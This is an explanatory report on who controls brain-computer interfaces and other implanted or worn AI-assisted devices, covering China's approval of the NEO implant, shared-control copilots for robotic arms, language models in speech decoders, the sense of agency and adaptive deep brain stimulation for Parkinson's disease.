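# Who controls human-AI hybrids: implanted and integrated machines under individual and collective control

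## What a human-AI hybrid is and what there is to control

A human-AI hybrid is a person whose body or nervous system works together with a machine that infers and acts partly on its own. The clearest cases today involve a brain-computer interface (BCI), a system that turns brain signals into commands for a device and in some designs sends signals back. A paralysed man imagines closing his hand, a program estimates from his brain signals that he wants to, and an air-driven glove closes his fingers for him. Other people wrote that program, placed the implant and licensed its sale, so the wearer (the person in or on whom the device works), the clinician, the manufacturer, the state and any network the device joins all have some claim to control what the glove does. This question of control predates the glove. The British engineer Kevin Warwick tested implants in his own arm around the turn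 of the century, and the European Commission's ethics advisers addressed the control of implants in a 2005 opinion. For implanted BCIs, however, the question concerned only research volunteers until the first one went on sale in 2026.

A hybrid differs from a person with an artificial hip because its machine makes inferences. The machine must estimate something it cannot observe directly, such as an intention or a coming symptom, and then act on the estimate. Scientific American's *Do Brain-Decoding Devices Threaten People's Privacy?* (2025) describes the case of Nancy Smith, who was paralysed in a car crash in 2008 and used an implant to play simple tunes by imagining an on-screen keyboard. The implant detected her intention to play hundreds of milliseconds before she consciously tried, and the piano seemed to her to play itself.

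It also matters whether the machine is worn or implanted. In April 2021 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IpsiHand, a wearable headset and hand exoskeleton for people recovering from a stroke. The exoskeleton moves the index and middle fingers when the headset detects a change in a particular brain rhythm. *Brain–Computer Interface-Controlled Exoskeletons in Clinical Neurorehabilitation* (2022) notes that it is a training device and cannot help anyone hold a toothbrush. It does seem to work as training. NeuroNews International's *Newly published BCI study confirms IpsiHand's ability to improve post-stroke motor function* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which IpsiHand users regained more arm function than people on a standard home exercise programme. Implants raise the question of control most sharply because users cannot take them off as they can a headset, and other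 people often hold the tools for adjusting them.

A person who only relies on AI, say by asking a chatbot for advice, is not a hybrid in this sense, because they still have to read the advice and decide what to do with it. The distinction is not always clear. One volunteer with an implant from Neuralink, Elon Musk's BCI company, cannot speak, and the chatbot Grok suggests and drafts replies for his synthetic voice. Grok would be a convenience on a phone, but here it stands between his brain signals and nearly everything other people hear from him.

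### From nerve signal to action and back

Nerve cells signal through brief changes in voltage. An electrode is a metal contact that detects these changes, and its position determines which ones it detects. A fine electrode inside the cortex, the brain's outer layer, can register single cells firing, while one on the surface registers the summed activity of many cells. On the scalp, bone and skin blur the signal further, so worn headsets reveal broad states such as alertness more readily than a particular movement. Tu (2026), in *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces*, sorts implants into those that penetrate the cortex, those that lie on its surface and those that sit inside a vein of the brain. Deeper placement generally gives a clearer signal but disturbs more tissue. Nobody can yet say with confidence how much more dangerous it is over the years because, as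 Tu finds, the patient groups are small and sometimes overlap, and long-term follow-up is incomplete.

The decoder, a program that estimates from nerve signals what the wearer intends, turns voltages into commands. It first has to learn which signals go with which intentions. In a typical calibration, the wearer alternates on cue between imagining a grasp and resting while the program records. During imagined grasping, the slower rhythms over the hand area weaken and the faster ones strengthen, and the program learns the pattern that separates the two states. In everyday use, a simple decoder then repeatedly computes the probability *p* that the wearer is trying to grasp, given the latest signals. When *p* rises above a threshold *θ*, the decoder sends the command to close.

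Setting that threshold is a small example of the problem of who controls a hybrid. With *θ* at 0.6, the glove responds readily but sometimes closes when the wearer didn't intend it to. At 0.95, it seldom closes by mistake but misses some real attempts to grasp. As long as the signals for grasping and resting overlap, no value of *θ* removes both errors, so somebody has to choose which one the wearer will experience more often.

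A stimulator works in the opposite direction, passing small pulses of current through an electrode to make nearby nerve cells fire or change their rhythm. Its main settings are the place, strength, length and frequency of the pulses. Cochlear implants stimulate the hearing nerve this way, and deep brain stimulators calm the tremor of Parkinson's disease. For decades, deep brain stimulators mostly used settings that a clinician had fixed in advance.

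An implant that both records and stimulates can provide closed-loop stimulation, adjusting its own output in response to what it measures in the body. The implant measures activity, a program infers the state of the brain, the stimulator delivers a pulse, and the next measurement shows the pulse's effect. The wearer need not give any command, and may not notice that anything has happened. The German company CorTec makes an implant of this kind, Brain Interchange, to support the recovery of movement after a stroke. Alexander (2026), in *Brain-computer interfaces are here but long road ahead*, reports that one patient also used his to control a computer by thought. CorTec's chief executive believes this is the first time a single implant has delivered both therapy and computer control. The same hardware can therefore carry out the wearer's commands at one moment and act on his brain at another,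 depending on the software.

### The field in late 2026

On 13 March 2026 China's National Medical Products Administration approved NEO (Neural Electronic Opportunity), made by the Shanghai company Neuracle, for commercial sale. It was the first invasive brain-computer interface that any country had approved for sale. "Invasive" here means that a surgeon opens the skull. NEO's eight electrodes rest on the dura, the tough membrane around the brain. Reuters wrongly reported at the time that they go directly into the brain. The implant is the size of a coin and sends its signals wirelessly to a decoder outside the body, which drives a glove.

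According to CGTN (2026), the Chinese state broadcaster, the approval covers only people aged 18 to 60 with a spinal cord injury in the neck, between levels C2 and C6. They must have been diagnosed more than a year ago and have been stable for at least six months after standard treatment. They must also be unable to grasp but still have some use of the upper arm, because the glove can close the hand but cannot move it to an object.

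The evidence behind the approval is encouraging but thin. Gong (2026), in *World's First BCI Device Registration Approved*, reports that 36 trial patients since 2023 all improved somewhat in grasping and could use the device at home about a month after surgery. Fudan University's *World's First BCI for Hand Movement Approved in China* (2026) reports 32 patients in the multi-hospital trial led by the university's Huashan Hospital; the larger figure may include people from earlier stages. Yicai Global's *China's Brain–Computer Interface Sector Gains Momentum as 120 Patients Live With Implants* (2026) reports twelve-month results that the hospital's president announced in December. In these, 81.3 percent of participants, which would be 26 of 32, had significantly better arm and hand function without any external device. NEO therefore seems both to replace a lost function and to help the nervous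 system recover some of it through training, two purposes that *Current status and future prospects of brain–computer interfaces* (2026) treats as distinct. But one participant trained for at least six hours a day, and the announced figures include no comparison group that trained as hard without an implant, so they cannot show how much of the recovery the implant caused.

Other Chinese devices are close behind. *今年是中国脑机接口的临床应用元年* (2026), a report by the Shanghai news outlet 澎湃新闻 (The Paper), lists more than 40 people with Beinao-1, which also rests outside the dura. Its developer plans to apply for approval in 2027. StairMed has placed electrodes inside the brains of 42 people for long-term use, and NeuroXess and Zhiran Medical began registration trials during the year. Hong Bo, chief scientist at Shanghai's Lingang Laboratory, says in the report that about 120 people in China have had a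 BCI implant for more than a month and still have it. The separate totals for Beinao-1, StairMed and NEO add up to slightly more, as one would expect, since his count leaves out removed and very recent implants.

The counts outside China are smaller and older. Neuralink had 21 trial participants in January 2026. Synchron, a New York company whose device sits in a blood vessel and needs no open brain surgery, had reported ten in November 2025. 脑机新声 (2026), in *中国脑机接口植入患者人数已达120人*, lists these figures beside China's but warns against comparing them directly, because the 120 come from many teams and the others from single companies. A world total is harder to establish. In November 2025 Scientific American estimated that roughly 90 people had ever received an implanted BCI for controlling assistive technology. Either China's count grew very quickly in a year or that estimate missed many Chinese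 participants, and probably both. Scientific American's *China just approved its first brain implant for commercial use* (2026) reports that no implanted BCI was on sale in the United States when China approved NEO. But Alexander describes the leading companies as moving towards pivotal trials, which regulators rely on for approval.

All these counts leave out cochlear implants and deep brain stimulators, which are far more common. They also leave out worn devices. Yicai Global reports that at least several hundred thousand patients in China alone have used a BCI that needs no surgery.

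### Six places where someone can decide

Different people control different aspects of an implant. A control point is a place where someone can decide what the device does, and six of them matter for nearly every implant.

| Control point | What someone decides there | Who can act |
|---|---|---|
| Momentary action | Whether the glove closes or a pulse fires now | Wearer and program, in varying shares |
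| Settings | Thresholds, limits on stimulation, modes of use | Clinician; wearer, within limits that others set |
| Software | How the program infers and responds | Manufacturer; regulator, where changes need approval; an intruder, if security fails |
| Data and connections | Where recordings go, what they train, which machines can reach the implant | Manufacturer, hospital, state; wearer, through consent |
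| Switching off and removal | Whether the device runs, and whether it stays in the body | Wearer, carer or clinician for the switch; surgeon for removal |
| Permission to sell or use | Who may have the device, and for what | Regulator, insurer, prescribing doctor; wearer, who can refuse |

Control here means determining what happens, oversight means noticing what happens and correcting it, and governance is the set of rules about who may do either. With the threshold *θ*, the person who chooses the value has control. A therapist who sees the glove closing at the wrong moments and has the value raised exercises oversight, and a rule that only trained staff may change it is part of governance. These roles can be split between different people. A wearer may be the first to notice a fault but be unable to correct it, and a regulator may write strict rules for a device whose daily behaviour it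 never sees.

The case of the first person to receive NEO commercially shows how the six points divide in practice. Surgeons at Huashan Hospital operated on the man, surnamed Xu, on 13 July 2026, ten years after he injured his neck in a car accident. He told Yicai Global that he can now pick up objects and pour water with the glove.

Xu starts each grasp by imagining it, and the glove opens when he stops. A decoder turns his attempt into movement, but it can miss a real attempt or act when he has made none. Chewing is a known difficulty because the jaw muscles produce electrical noise that a cruder decoder classifies as an attempt to grasp. Xu can also choose only among the movements the glove can make. He would like finer finger movements and a lighter system, and he depends on Neuracle to provide them.

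Xu has less control over the settings and the software. *The first invasive brain-machine interface medical device approved for market* (gmt8press, 2026) reproduces the regulator's list of the system's parts, which includes separate software for decoding, medical testing and clinical management. The names suggest that hospital staff run the last two. Xu can practise until his signals are clearer and can ask for a new calibration, but only the company can change how the program recognises a grasp. By contrast, Wang Ning, who was paralysed by a tumour six years ago, can rewrite his own software. He came to a Shanghai conference in December as an independent developer, with a brain-controlled wheelchair and wearable devices he had built himself. The wearable system he showed needs no surgery and can be taken off at any time, which makes this kind of independence much easier to achieve.

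Xu's recordings may be valuable to others. According to Fudan University, Huashan Hospital has started an alliance that pools recordings from inside the skull to train its own AI model of the brain. 澎湃新闻 reports plans for a national brain-data centre with nodes in Shanghai and Beijing. It is not public whether Xu's data will go to either. Dhawan (2026) observes in *China's First Commercial Brain Implant Shows Why Neurotechnology Needs Governance* that one signature at implantation typically covers clinical use, research and any later commercial or AI training use. If Xu signed such a form, he agreed to all of these uses before the recordings existed.

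The implant has no battery. It draws power through the skin from a coil that a magnet holds against the scalp, so lifting the coil away switches it off. Xu may not be able to do this unaided, because he needed the device in the first place because he cannot grasp objects. Removing the implant requires another operation and a surgeon who agrees to perform it.

The implant first required permission, mostly from others rather than from him. The regulator approved the device and set the rules for who could have it. Within 48 hours, Dhawan reports, the national insurance authority gave it a billing code, which hospitals need in order to charge for it. A doctor at Huashan wrote the first prescription on the day of the operation. A Shanghai insurance scheme pays up to 30 percent of the cost, so other candidates may be unable to have the implant because they can't afford the rest. By 5 December surgeons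 had completed 14 commercial implantations. The regulator's approval covered whether NEO is safe and effective for its medical purpose, but not who controls the brain recordings afterwards, how long a company may keep them or whether it may train AI on them.

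## How a person and an AI share one movement or sentence

Xu's glove can make only a few movements, so little is left to decide once its decoder has detected a grasp. A robotic arm over a table with four blocks is harder to control. The decoder may supply a rough direction, but that doesn't determine which block the wearer wants, when to lower the gripper or how to close it. An AI copilot is a program that infers the wearer's goal from the decoder's command and other information, such as a camera image, and helps carry it out. The arm then moves under the influence of both the command and the copilot. Engineers call this shared control.

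### When the two commands disagree

The simplest way to combine the commands is a weighted average:

u = (1 − α)u_person + αu_AI

Here u_person is the velocity that the decoder reads from the wearer's brain, u_AI is the velocity that the copilot computes, and u is what the arm receives. The machine's share, α, lies between 0 and 1. At 0 the copilot has no influence, and at 1 the wearer has none. (The formula extends to several people steering one device, which a later section takes up.)

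Suppose the wearer steers the arm left at 10 centimetres per second, while the copilot infers a goal on the right and computes 10 centimetres per second in that direction. If α, the copilot's weight, is 0.4, the arm moves left at 2 centimetres per second, since 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the decoder delivers the same leftward intention at half strength, 5 centimetres per second, the sum becomes 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 10 = −1, and the arm moves right even though α has not changed.

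In general, the AI's command outweighs an opposing command from the person once the AI's share, α, exceeds |u_person| / (|u_person| + |u_AI|). This threshold is one half when the two commands are equally strong, and one third when the person's command is half as strong as the AI's.

A noisy decoder produces weak commands however hard the wearer tries. If it reads the direction correctly in three updates out of four and backwards in the fourth, the errors partly cancel the correct readings, and the average command has half the intended strength. If it is right only 60 percent of the time, the average drops to a fifth, and the copilot outweighs the wearer once its share exceeds one sixth. People with the poorest signals therefore lose control at the lowest values of α. Designers also have the most reason to set α high for these people, because the copilot helps them finish tasks they otherwise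 could not.

None of this is visible when the wearer and the copilot have the same target. If both commands point left at 10 centimetres per second, the arm moves left at that speed whatever the value of α. In laboratory tasks, researchers usually tell participants which target to aim for and count how often they reach it. That is a sensible measure of usefulness, but it reveals little about which of the two would prevail if their targets differed.

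### Two copilots at UCLA

Jonathan Kao's laboratory at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) built one AI copilot for a cursor and another for a robotic arm, and published the results in *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025). Four people took part, three without motor impairments and one paralysed from the waist down, according to UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025). They wore caps that recorded electroencephalography (EEG), the brain's electrical activity at the scalp. EEG signals are weak and blurred, so a copilot should matter most for them.

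In the cursor task, participants had to reach targets arranged in a ring and stay on each for half a second. *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces*, a 2026 review, reports gains in hit rate of 3.9-fold for the paralysed participant and 2.1-fold on average for the others. The cursor copilot is a neural network that learned by trial and error over 1.2 million steps. It has a memory, so its output depends on what has recently happened in the trial as well as on the latest command. Its pull on the cursor can change from moment to moment, unlike the constant u_AI in the example above.

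The arm copilot departs further from the averaging rule. The wearer steers the arm across the table, while an object-recognition program finds the blocks and the crosses that mark their destinations. The copilot sets the gripper's height according to its distance from the nearest available block or cross. When the arm comes within 2.54 centimetres (one inch) of the centre of a block or cross, it picks up or puts down the block by itself. In the formula, α jumps to 1 at that distance. After each action, the arm cannot start another for five seconds, which gives the wearer time to steer away.

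Without this copilot, the paralysed participant failed all 32 trials of picking up a single block and placing it at a target. With it, he succeeded in 10 of 32. The other participants' successes with the copilot rose from 10 to 25 out of 32, from 3 to 8 out of 16, and from 12 to 30 out of 32. The paralysed participant did much better on a longer task, moving all four blocks in a prescribed order. UCLA Samueli reports that he completed it in about six and a half minutes with the copilot and could not complete it without. The 2026 review gives his success rate on this task as 93 percent, which would fit 26 of the 28 blocks in his seven runs.

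The tasks' different rules probably explain much of the gap. A single-block trial ended as soon as he put the block down anywhere, or after 40 seconds of movement. In the long task he could pick a misplaced block up again and move it, so a good part of his control came from correcting the arm afterwards.

In four of those seven runs, the arm used a stricter rule, acting only on the goal that scored highest on a combination of distance and the participant's steering direction. Twice the arm entered the circle around a target and did not release the block, and once it picked up the wrong one. The participant could at least predict what the arm would do under the cruder rule, which used distance alone. But the blocks stood 12 to 14 centimetres apart, with clear lanes between the circles. On a cluttered kitchen table, the circles would overlap, and the program would need a way to choose between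 objects.

The team also trained the decoder to detect intended movement rather than gaze, because otherwise a glance at a block might have counted as a command to fetch it. In some training trials, a prompt such as "left leg" appeared at a random place on the screen, so a decoder that relied on eye movements would have done badly.

Eduardo Fernández, a bioengineer quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *AI used to improve brain-computer interfaces for people with paralysis*, calls the study a preliminary proof of concept, with one patient and no everyday tasks. The team tested two more people with paralysis for a day but did not continue, because the EEG signals from their attempted leg movements were too weak. The results therefore leave out the people with the weakest signals. Fernández also says that the copilot helps without taking control away from the user. That is true of choosing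 the block but less true of the grasp, which the arm carries out alone.

Other systems similarly leave users the choices that matter most to them. In *Shared Control of Bimanual Robotic Limbs With a Brain-Machine Interface for Self-Feeding*, the user decides which food to eat and how big a piece to cut, and two robotic arms do the rest. A single α cannot describe this division, because the user has almost full control over what to eat but almost none over how the knife moves. Some users may want more control over the movement itself. *Semi-Autonomous Robotic Arm Reaching With Hybrid Gaze–Brain Machine Interface* cites earlier work in which users preferred more control even though full machine control completed the task more effectively.

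It can also be hard to tell how much a machine contributes. Only 18 (27 percent) of the studies covered in *A Comprehensive Review of Endogenous EEG-Based BCIs for Dynamic Device Control* explicitly discuss shared control. But in many of the others, the device also took a high-level command from the brain and used its own sensors to carry it out.

### What the decoder counts as an intention

The formula treats u_person as known, but it is an estimate decoded from brain activity. The activity that accompanies an imagined movement shifts from day to day, so a decoder that worked on Monday may misread the same intention on Thursday.

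Karunesh Ganguly's group at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) studied this drift in a man who could not speak or move after a stroke. In *Flexible regulation of representations on a drifting manifold* (2023), Natraj, Seko and colleagues used a grid of 128 electrodes on the surface of his brain to record its activity on ten days while he imagined simple movements. A program could tell from the activity alone which day a recording came from with 91 percent accuracy. After the researchers subtracted each day's average, accuracy fell to 11 percent, about the level of guessing. The patterns for thumb, head and tongue had shifted together, keeping their positions relative to one another.

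Natraj and colleagues trained the decoder on recordings from many days, so that its training data already contained the drift in the signals, and then left it fixed for more than seven months. UCSF Health's *How a Paralyzed Man Moved a Robotic Arm Using a Brain-Computer Interface* credits the group's success to an AI model that can adjust to such changes, which makes it sound as if the decoder kept relearning. With the robotic arm, the man could pick up, turn and move blocks, and could take a cup from a cabinet and hold it to a water dispenser. UCSF Health does mention a 15-minute "tune-up" months later to correct for accumulated drift.

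He did much of the adapting. He steered the arm by imagining a small set of movements. An imagined head movement, for instance, stood for one direction of the arm. In early sessions without feedback, the decoder picked the right one of seven movements 68 percent of the time. Accuracy rose to 80 percent when an arrow on the screen showed him the decoder's output, and to 86 percent after the team retrained the decoder on those trials. His brain activity also became far less variable while he used the interface, which made the movements easier to tell apart. A fixed decoder gives the user something stable to learn, much as a keyboard does.

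When retraining the decoder, the researchers assumed that the man always meant to move the arrow towards the target they had shown him. This is reasonable in a laboratory, but at home nobody sets the target, so a decoder that kept retraining itself would need another record of what he had meant. If it used the copilot's inferred goals, it would gradually learn to treat the copilot's mistakes as his intentions.

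### How a language model finishes a sentence

Speech devices share control over words in much the same way. The decoder turns activity in the motor cortex into probabilities for speech sounds. A language model, a program that has learned which words tend to occur together, then helps turn the sounds into sentences. In a simple version, the device picks the words with the highest score:

score = P(signals | words) × P(words)^λ

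The first factor measures how well the words fit the brain signals, and the second measures how likely they are in ordinary language. The exponent λ sets the weight of the language model, roughly as α sets the copilot's share.

A farmer who can no longer speak might try to say "bring me the goat". "Goat" and "coat" begin with almost the same tongue movement. If the signals favour "goat" by 3 to 1 but the language model rates "coat" 20 times likelier, "coat" wins by 20 to 3 when λ, the model's weight, is 1. It wins at any λ above about 0.37, which is ln 3 / ln 20. If the signals had favoured "goat" by 30 to 1, "goat" would have won even with λ at 1. When signals are weak, the farmer loses control over his words, just as the wearer of the robotic arm loses control over direction, and the unusual things he wants to say are the most likely to be replaced.

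The language model also makes mistakes harder to notice. Without it, the decoder might produce "bring me the goab", which is obviously wrong. With it, the farmer's request for a goat becomes a fluent request for a coat, and his carer fetches one. A device that shows the text before speaking it lets the farmer reject the sentence, but he may have to do so through the same unreliable decoder and then attempt the same improbable sentence again. After a few tries, he may settle for a less precise phrase, such as "the animal".

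Language models do far more good than harm here, since most of what people say is fairly predictable and raw decoder output can be nearly unreadable. But a low average error rate across all sentences can hide a much higher one for names, jokes and unexpected requests. Grok has a larger role for the Neuralink volunteer whose replies it drafts, because it suggests what to say as well as which word a sound belonged to.

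A decoder can also pick up words that the person did not mean to say aloud. *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (2025) reports that researchers decoded imagined sentences in real time from recordings of four participants. This could spare people the tiring effort of attempting to speak. But because silent speech can be decoded from the same area as attempted speech, a device needs a way to distinguish sentences the user wants spoken from those they are only thinking. One option is a deliberate signal that starts and stops decoding, which would let the user decide whether to speak.

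### Feeling in control and being in control

Most people judge whether they control a movement by their sense of agency, the feeling of causing an action. This feeling normally arises when what a person sees and feels matches the command their brain sent. An experimenter with access to a person's brain-computer interface (BCI) can deliberately create a mismatch.

Serino, Bockbrader and colleagues (2022), in *Sense of Agency for intracortical brain machine interfaces*, studied the sense of control in a man paralysed by a neck injury who had used his brain implant for two years. Ninety-six electrodes in his motor cortex recorded his attempts to open or close his hand or to bend or straighten his thumb. Electrodes on the skin of his forearm then contracted his muscles to produce the movement. In half the trials, the researchers made the system show or carry out the opposite movement. After each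 trial, they asked him whether he had felt in control.

With only a virtual hand to go by, he said yes in 94 percent of the matching trials and 5 percent of the reversed ones. With only the movement of his own hidden hand to go by, the figures were 98 and 9 percent. The researchers then combined the two:

| Virtual hand on the screen | His own hand | Trials in which he felt in control |
|---|---|---|
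| Matched his command | Matched his command | 100% |
| Did the opposite | Matched his command | 69% |
| Matched his command | Did the opposite | 52% |
| Did the opposite | Did the opposite | 8% |

In the third row, the machine made his hand do the opposite of what he had commanded. He could not see his hand, and in about half the trials the picture on the screen was enough for him to feel in control of the movement. He was unsure of these answers, with an average confidence of 55 out of 100, compared with 84 when everything matched.

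The experiment also exposed a weakness in the blending rule, which is that u_person depends partly on what the machine does. Before each movement, activity in his motor cortex reflected what he intended. After the stimulation began, the activity came to resemble the movement the machine was imposing, and from about 0.4 seconds the decoder's output shifted too. When the stimulation was wrong, the decoder found less evidence for his intended movement and more for the opposite one. If a copilot starts moving the wearer's muscles in the wrong direction, the decoder could therefore read the resulting brain activity as a command to continue.

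These results come from one unusually practised man, and Serino and colleagues warn that some may be peculiar to him. He had little feeling in his hand and may have learned to recognise each movement from the tingling of the electrodes. Still, the feeling of control seems to be more than a by-product. In trials where the screen showed the wrong movement but his hand made the right one, the decoder performed better when he felt in control than when he did not, even though the feedback was the same.

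Nancy Smith's self-playing piano was the reverse case. She caused the notes without feeling that she did, probably because they came early. *Pre-movement sensorimotor oscillations shape the sense of agency by gating cortical connectivity* reuses data from the man in Serino's experiment, adds healthy volunteers, and also links the feeling of control to brain rhythms that precede the action.

An older study may be the most telling one for copilots. Evans, Gale and colleagues (2015), in *Visual Feedback Dominates the Sense of Agency for Brain-Machine Actions*, found that people generally feel less in control when the feedback differs from what the decoder read, except when the difference corrects an action they were controlling badly. Copilots are designed to make such corrections. A wearer whose arm reaches the right cup may sincerely report having moved it there, whether the copilot supplied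 a tenth of the movement or nine tenths. Such reports are good evidence that the device suits the person, but finding out who determined the movement requires logging the wearer's and the copilot's commands and examining the moments when they differed.

Short experiments may miss how the sense of agency changes over a day. *How using brain-machine interfaces influences the human sense of agency* (Caspar, De Beir and colleagues, 2021) notes that users of brain-computer interfaces lack much of the bodily feedback of ordinary movement, control the device less well and tire more.

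### Machines that move the wearer's muscles

In Serino's experiment, a signal from the man's brain triggered the stimulation, but the hardware can work without one. A computer can choose when electrodes on the skin pass a current that contracts the muscles beneath. *Grand Challenges around Designing Computers' Control Over Our Bodies* (Mueller, Gonzalez-Franco and colleagues, 2026) reports what 24 specialists concluded after discussing such devices for a week. Its examples include stimulators for physical therapy, leg exoskeletons that adjust how much help they give, and a game that uses small shocks to make players let go of a button.

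Some of these devices only prompt a movement and leave the person to make it. Others generate the movement, and if the stimulation is strong enough, resisting it is difficult or impossible in the moment. When a wearer and a copilot disagree over a robotic arm, the wearer's own body isn't involved, but with muscle stimulation both commands act on the same limb, and the stronger contraction determines how it moves.

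A machine can also act first without the person noticing. *The effect of electrical muscle stimulation on intentional binding and explicit sense of agency* (Nagai, Matsui and colleagues, 2024) describes earlier studies in which stimulation made people press a button faster than they could have alone. When the timing was tuned to each person, they still felt that they had pressed it themselves. They had already been about to press it, so the machine determined when the finger moved but did not choose the action. Those studies relied on asking people, and Nagai's team wanted an indirect measure as well. They used people's tendency to perceive a shorter delay between an action and its result when the action is intentional.

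Applying this to cases where the person had not yet decided is dangerous. To the person, a stimulator that speeds up a press they were about to make could feel quite similar to one that triggers a press they were still considering. Mueller and colleagues note that even subtle movements driven by a system can shift people's sense that they authored an action or are responsible for it.

### Letting the wearer say no

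Since the wearer's feelings are an unreliable guide, some protection has to come from the design. In the simplest design, the copilot highlights the cup it has inferred as the goal, and the arm moves only if the wearer confirms. Alternatively, the arm can move after a short delay unless the wearer vetoes the movement. If the wearer's signals fade, the arm does nothing under the first design but does whatever the copilot has inferred under the second. A veto is probably better for a drink of water, because confirming every step is exhausting, but most people would presumably want to confirm before sending a message or spending money.

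A person's objection can be involuntary. When someone notices an error, their brain responds in a characteristic way that EEG can sometimes detect. *Human in the collaborative loop* lists the EEG signature of an error in carrying out an action among the signals that designers often use to train brain-controlled systems. In principle, a robot could stop when it detects that response, without a command from the wearer.

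How well this would work depends on how often the copilot and the detector are wrong. Suppose the copilot infers the wrong goal in 10 of 100 actions, and the detector catches 80 percent of these errors but also raises a false alarm on 10 percent of the correct actions. The detector then stops 8 of the 10 wrong actions and 9 of the 90 correct ones. Two errors get through, and more than half of the 17 stops are mistakes. As with the threshold on Xu's glove, a higher setting would reduce false stops but miss more errors.

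A veto sent through brain signals also fails for the people who need it most, because poor signals make it harder both to steer the device and to veto what it does. A separate channel is safer if the wearer can still blink, sniff or press something with a shoulder.

The machine can also block the user's commands. According to *A Comprehensive Review of Endogenous EEG-Based BCIs for Dynamic Device Control*, shared control in moving devices has mainly been used for emergency stops, obstacle avoidance and partly automatic navigation. Few users would object if a wheelchair blocked a command to drive into a wall, but they might object if it also kept them off a steep ramp they had used for years. Someone therefore has to decide which of the machine's blocks the user can override.

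A person can veto a machine's choice only if there is time between the choice and its effect. The UCLA arm allows a kind of veto, since the wearer can steer around a block before the gripper takes over, and a speech device can show a sentence before speaking it. A muscle stimulator that works by acting faster than its wearer leaves no time for a veto, so the wearer can refuse only beforehand, by limiting when it may fire or leaving it off.

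## How a self-adjusting implant decides, and who sets its limits

The wearer of a muscle stimulator can at least feel the limb move, but someone with a closed-loop brain stimulator may not feel it act. People therefore control the brain stimulator mostly in advance, by choosing what it measures, how it responds and what limits it must stay within.

The most widely available example treats Parkinson's disease, in which the brain loses cells that make the chemical dopamine, and movement becomes slow, stiff and often shaky. The drug levodopa makes up for some of the loss but wears off between doses. In deep brain stimulation, a surgeon places electrodes in a small region deep in the brain, usually the subthalamic nucleus, and a generator under the skin sends pulses through them. A conventional stimulator delivers a constant current, which may be too weak when the drug has worn off and too strong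 just after a dose, when drug and current together can cause dyskinesia, or involuntary twisting movements. Adaptive deep brain stimulation raises the current as the drug wears off and lowers it as the next dose takes effect.

### From a brain rhythm to a change in current

In Parkinson's disease, electrical activity in the subthalamic nucleus tends to rise and fall in step, about 13 to 30 times a second. This beta rhythm strengthens as slowness and stiffness get worse, and weakens when levodopa or stimulation takes effect. Stanslaski, Summers and colleagues (2024), in *Sensing data and methodology from the Adaptive DBS Algorithm for Personalized Therapy*, explain how Medtronic's Percept implant uses this rhythm. The electrodes that deliver the pulses also record the voltage around them. The implant uses these recordings to compute the rhythm's strength in a narrow frequency band around the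 patient's own peak, then compares it with thresholds that a clinician has set.

The slower of its two modes uses two thresholds. If P is the strength of the rhythm and I is the current:

- when P > θ_high, I rises
- when P lies between θ_low and θ_high, I stays the same
- when P < θ_low, I falls
- I never goes below I_min or above I_max

By default, the current takes 2.5 minutes to rise and 5 minutes to fall. A faster mode uses a single threshold and moves the current between its lower and upper limits in a quarter of a second, to cut long bursts of the rhythm short.

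The clinician finds the four values by trial. With the patient off medication, the clinician sets the upper limit at the highest current that controls symptoms with minimal side effects. With the patient on medication, the clinician sets the lower limit at the weakest current that still controls symptoms. The clinician then takes the patient off medication again and measures the rhythm for 30 seconds at each limit. The rhythm's average strength at the lower limit becomes the upper threshold, and its average strength at the upper limit becomes the lower threshold. Earlier systems could reduce the current to zero, but in at least one study this sometimes let symptoms return.

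Suppose a clinician has set a patient's limits at 2.0 and 3.0 milliamps, and her thresholds at 6 and 10 on an arbitrary scale of rhythm strength. Suppose also that the current takes 2.5 minutes to rise across the whole range and 5 minutes to fall, so it rises by 0.4 milliamps a minute and falls by 0.2. At 11:00 her morning levodopa is wearing off and the rhythm's strength reaches 12. The current starts to rise from 2.0 and reaches 2.6 after a minute and a half. By then the strength has dropped to 8, and the current stops rising. She takes her next pill at 11:20. By noon the drug is working, the strength falls to 5, and the current returns to 2.0 in three minutes. It stops there because 2.0 is the lower limit, although the strength is still below 6.

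The implant set the patient's current to 2.6 milliamps that morning, within limits from her clinician that excluded 1.5 and 3.5. The clinician had also set how strong the rhythm must be before the current changes, and the patient chose when to take her pill. In the trial that tested this system, clinicians set the limits, but patients could pause the adaptive mode at any time and return to their earlier fixed settings.

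The limits matter most when the implant makes a mistake. Koeglsperger, Scherer and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease*, warn that electrical signals from the heart and movement can contaminate the recording and trigger a change in current. If such interference registered as a strength of 12 that afternoon, the current would climb to 3.0 milliamps and stay there. The upper limit would keep the error small, but the clinician found that limit while the patient was off medication, so 3.0 milliamps with a full dose might still cause dyskinesia. The patient would probably be the first to notice, and pausing the adaptive mode would stop it.

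Percept does not learn, because its thresholds stay fixed until a clinician changes them. *Superintelligence, Superintimate*, a 2026 essay on the website of MIT's college of computing, describes reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, as the dominant approach to adaptive stimulation, though this may be true only of research. For learning systems, the essay proposes a pre-approved range of voltages, frequencies and pulse widths, with a clinical review whenever the program leaves it. Percept's two limits are a simple version of this. But a learning program could stay within the range and still gradually come to spend all day at the permitted maximum, so a review would also need to look at how the current was spread over time.

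The rhythm is also an incomplete guide to how the patient is doing. According to Koeglsperger and colleagues, it tracks tremor poorly, and its relation to mood and thinking is weak and inconsistent. It drops during deep sleep, so the implant lowers the current at night. *Local Field Potential Biomarkers of Non‐Motor Symptoms in Parkinson's Disease* (Gobeil, Guillemette and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that using the same thresholds day and night would leave sleeping patients with too little stimulation. It also describes a small pilot study in which a second detector recognised sleep and switched the stimulator to a constant current until the patient woke. Setting up the device this way required someone to decide that good sleep was worth the extra current.

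### From early trials to a commercial system

Simon Little and colleagues published an early trial of single-threshold stimulation in 2013. Stanslaski and colleagues recount that the stimulation worked in patients off medication even though the stimulator was at its high level less than half the time. Whether patients noticed the adjustments, for instance as tingling, depended on how fast the current changed. A slow ramp is therefore more comfortable, but it also removes the patient's cue that the implant has changed the current. In *Adaptive deep brain stimulation in a freely moving parkinsonian patient* (2015), Rosa, Arlotti and colleagues tried a portable device on one person who could move about, because nobody had yet tested the method for long outside a fixed set-up.

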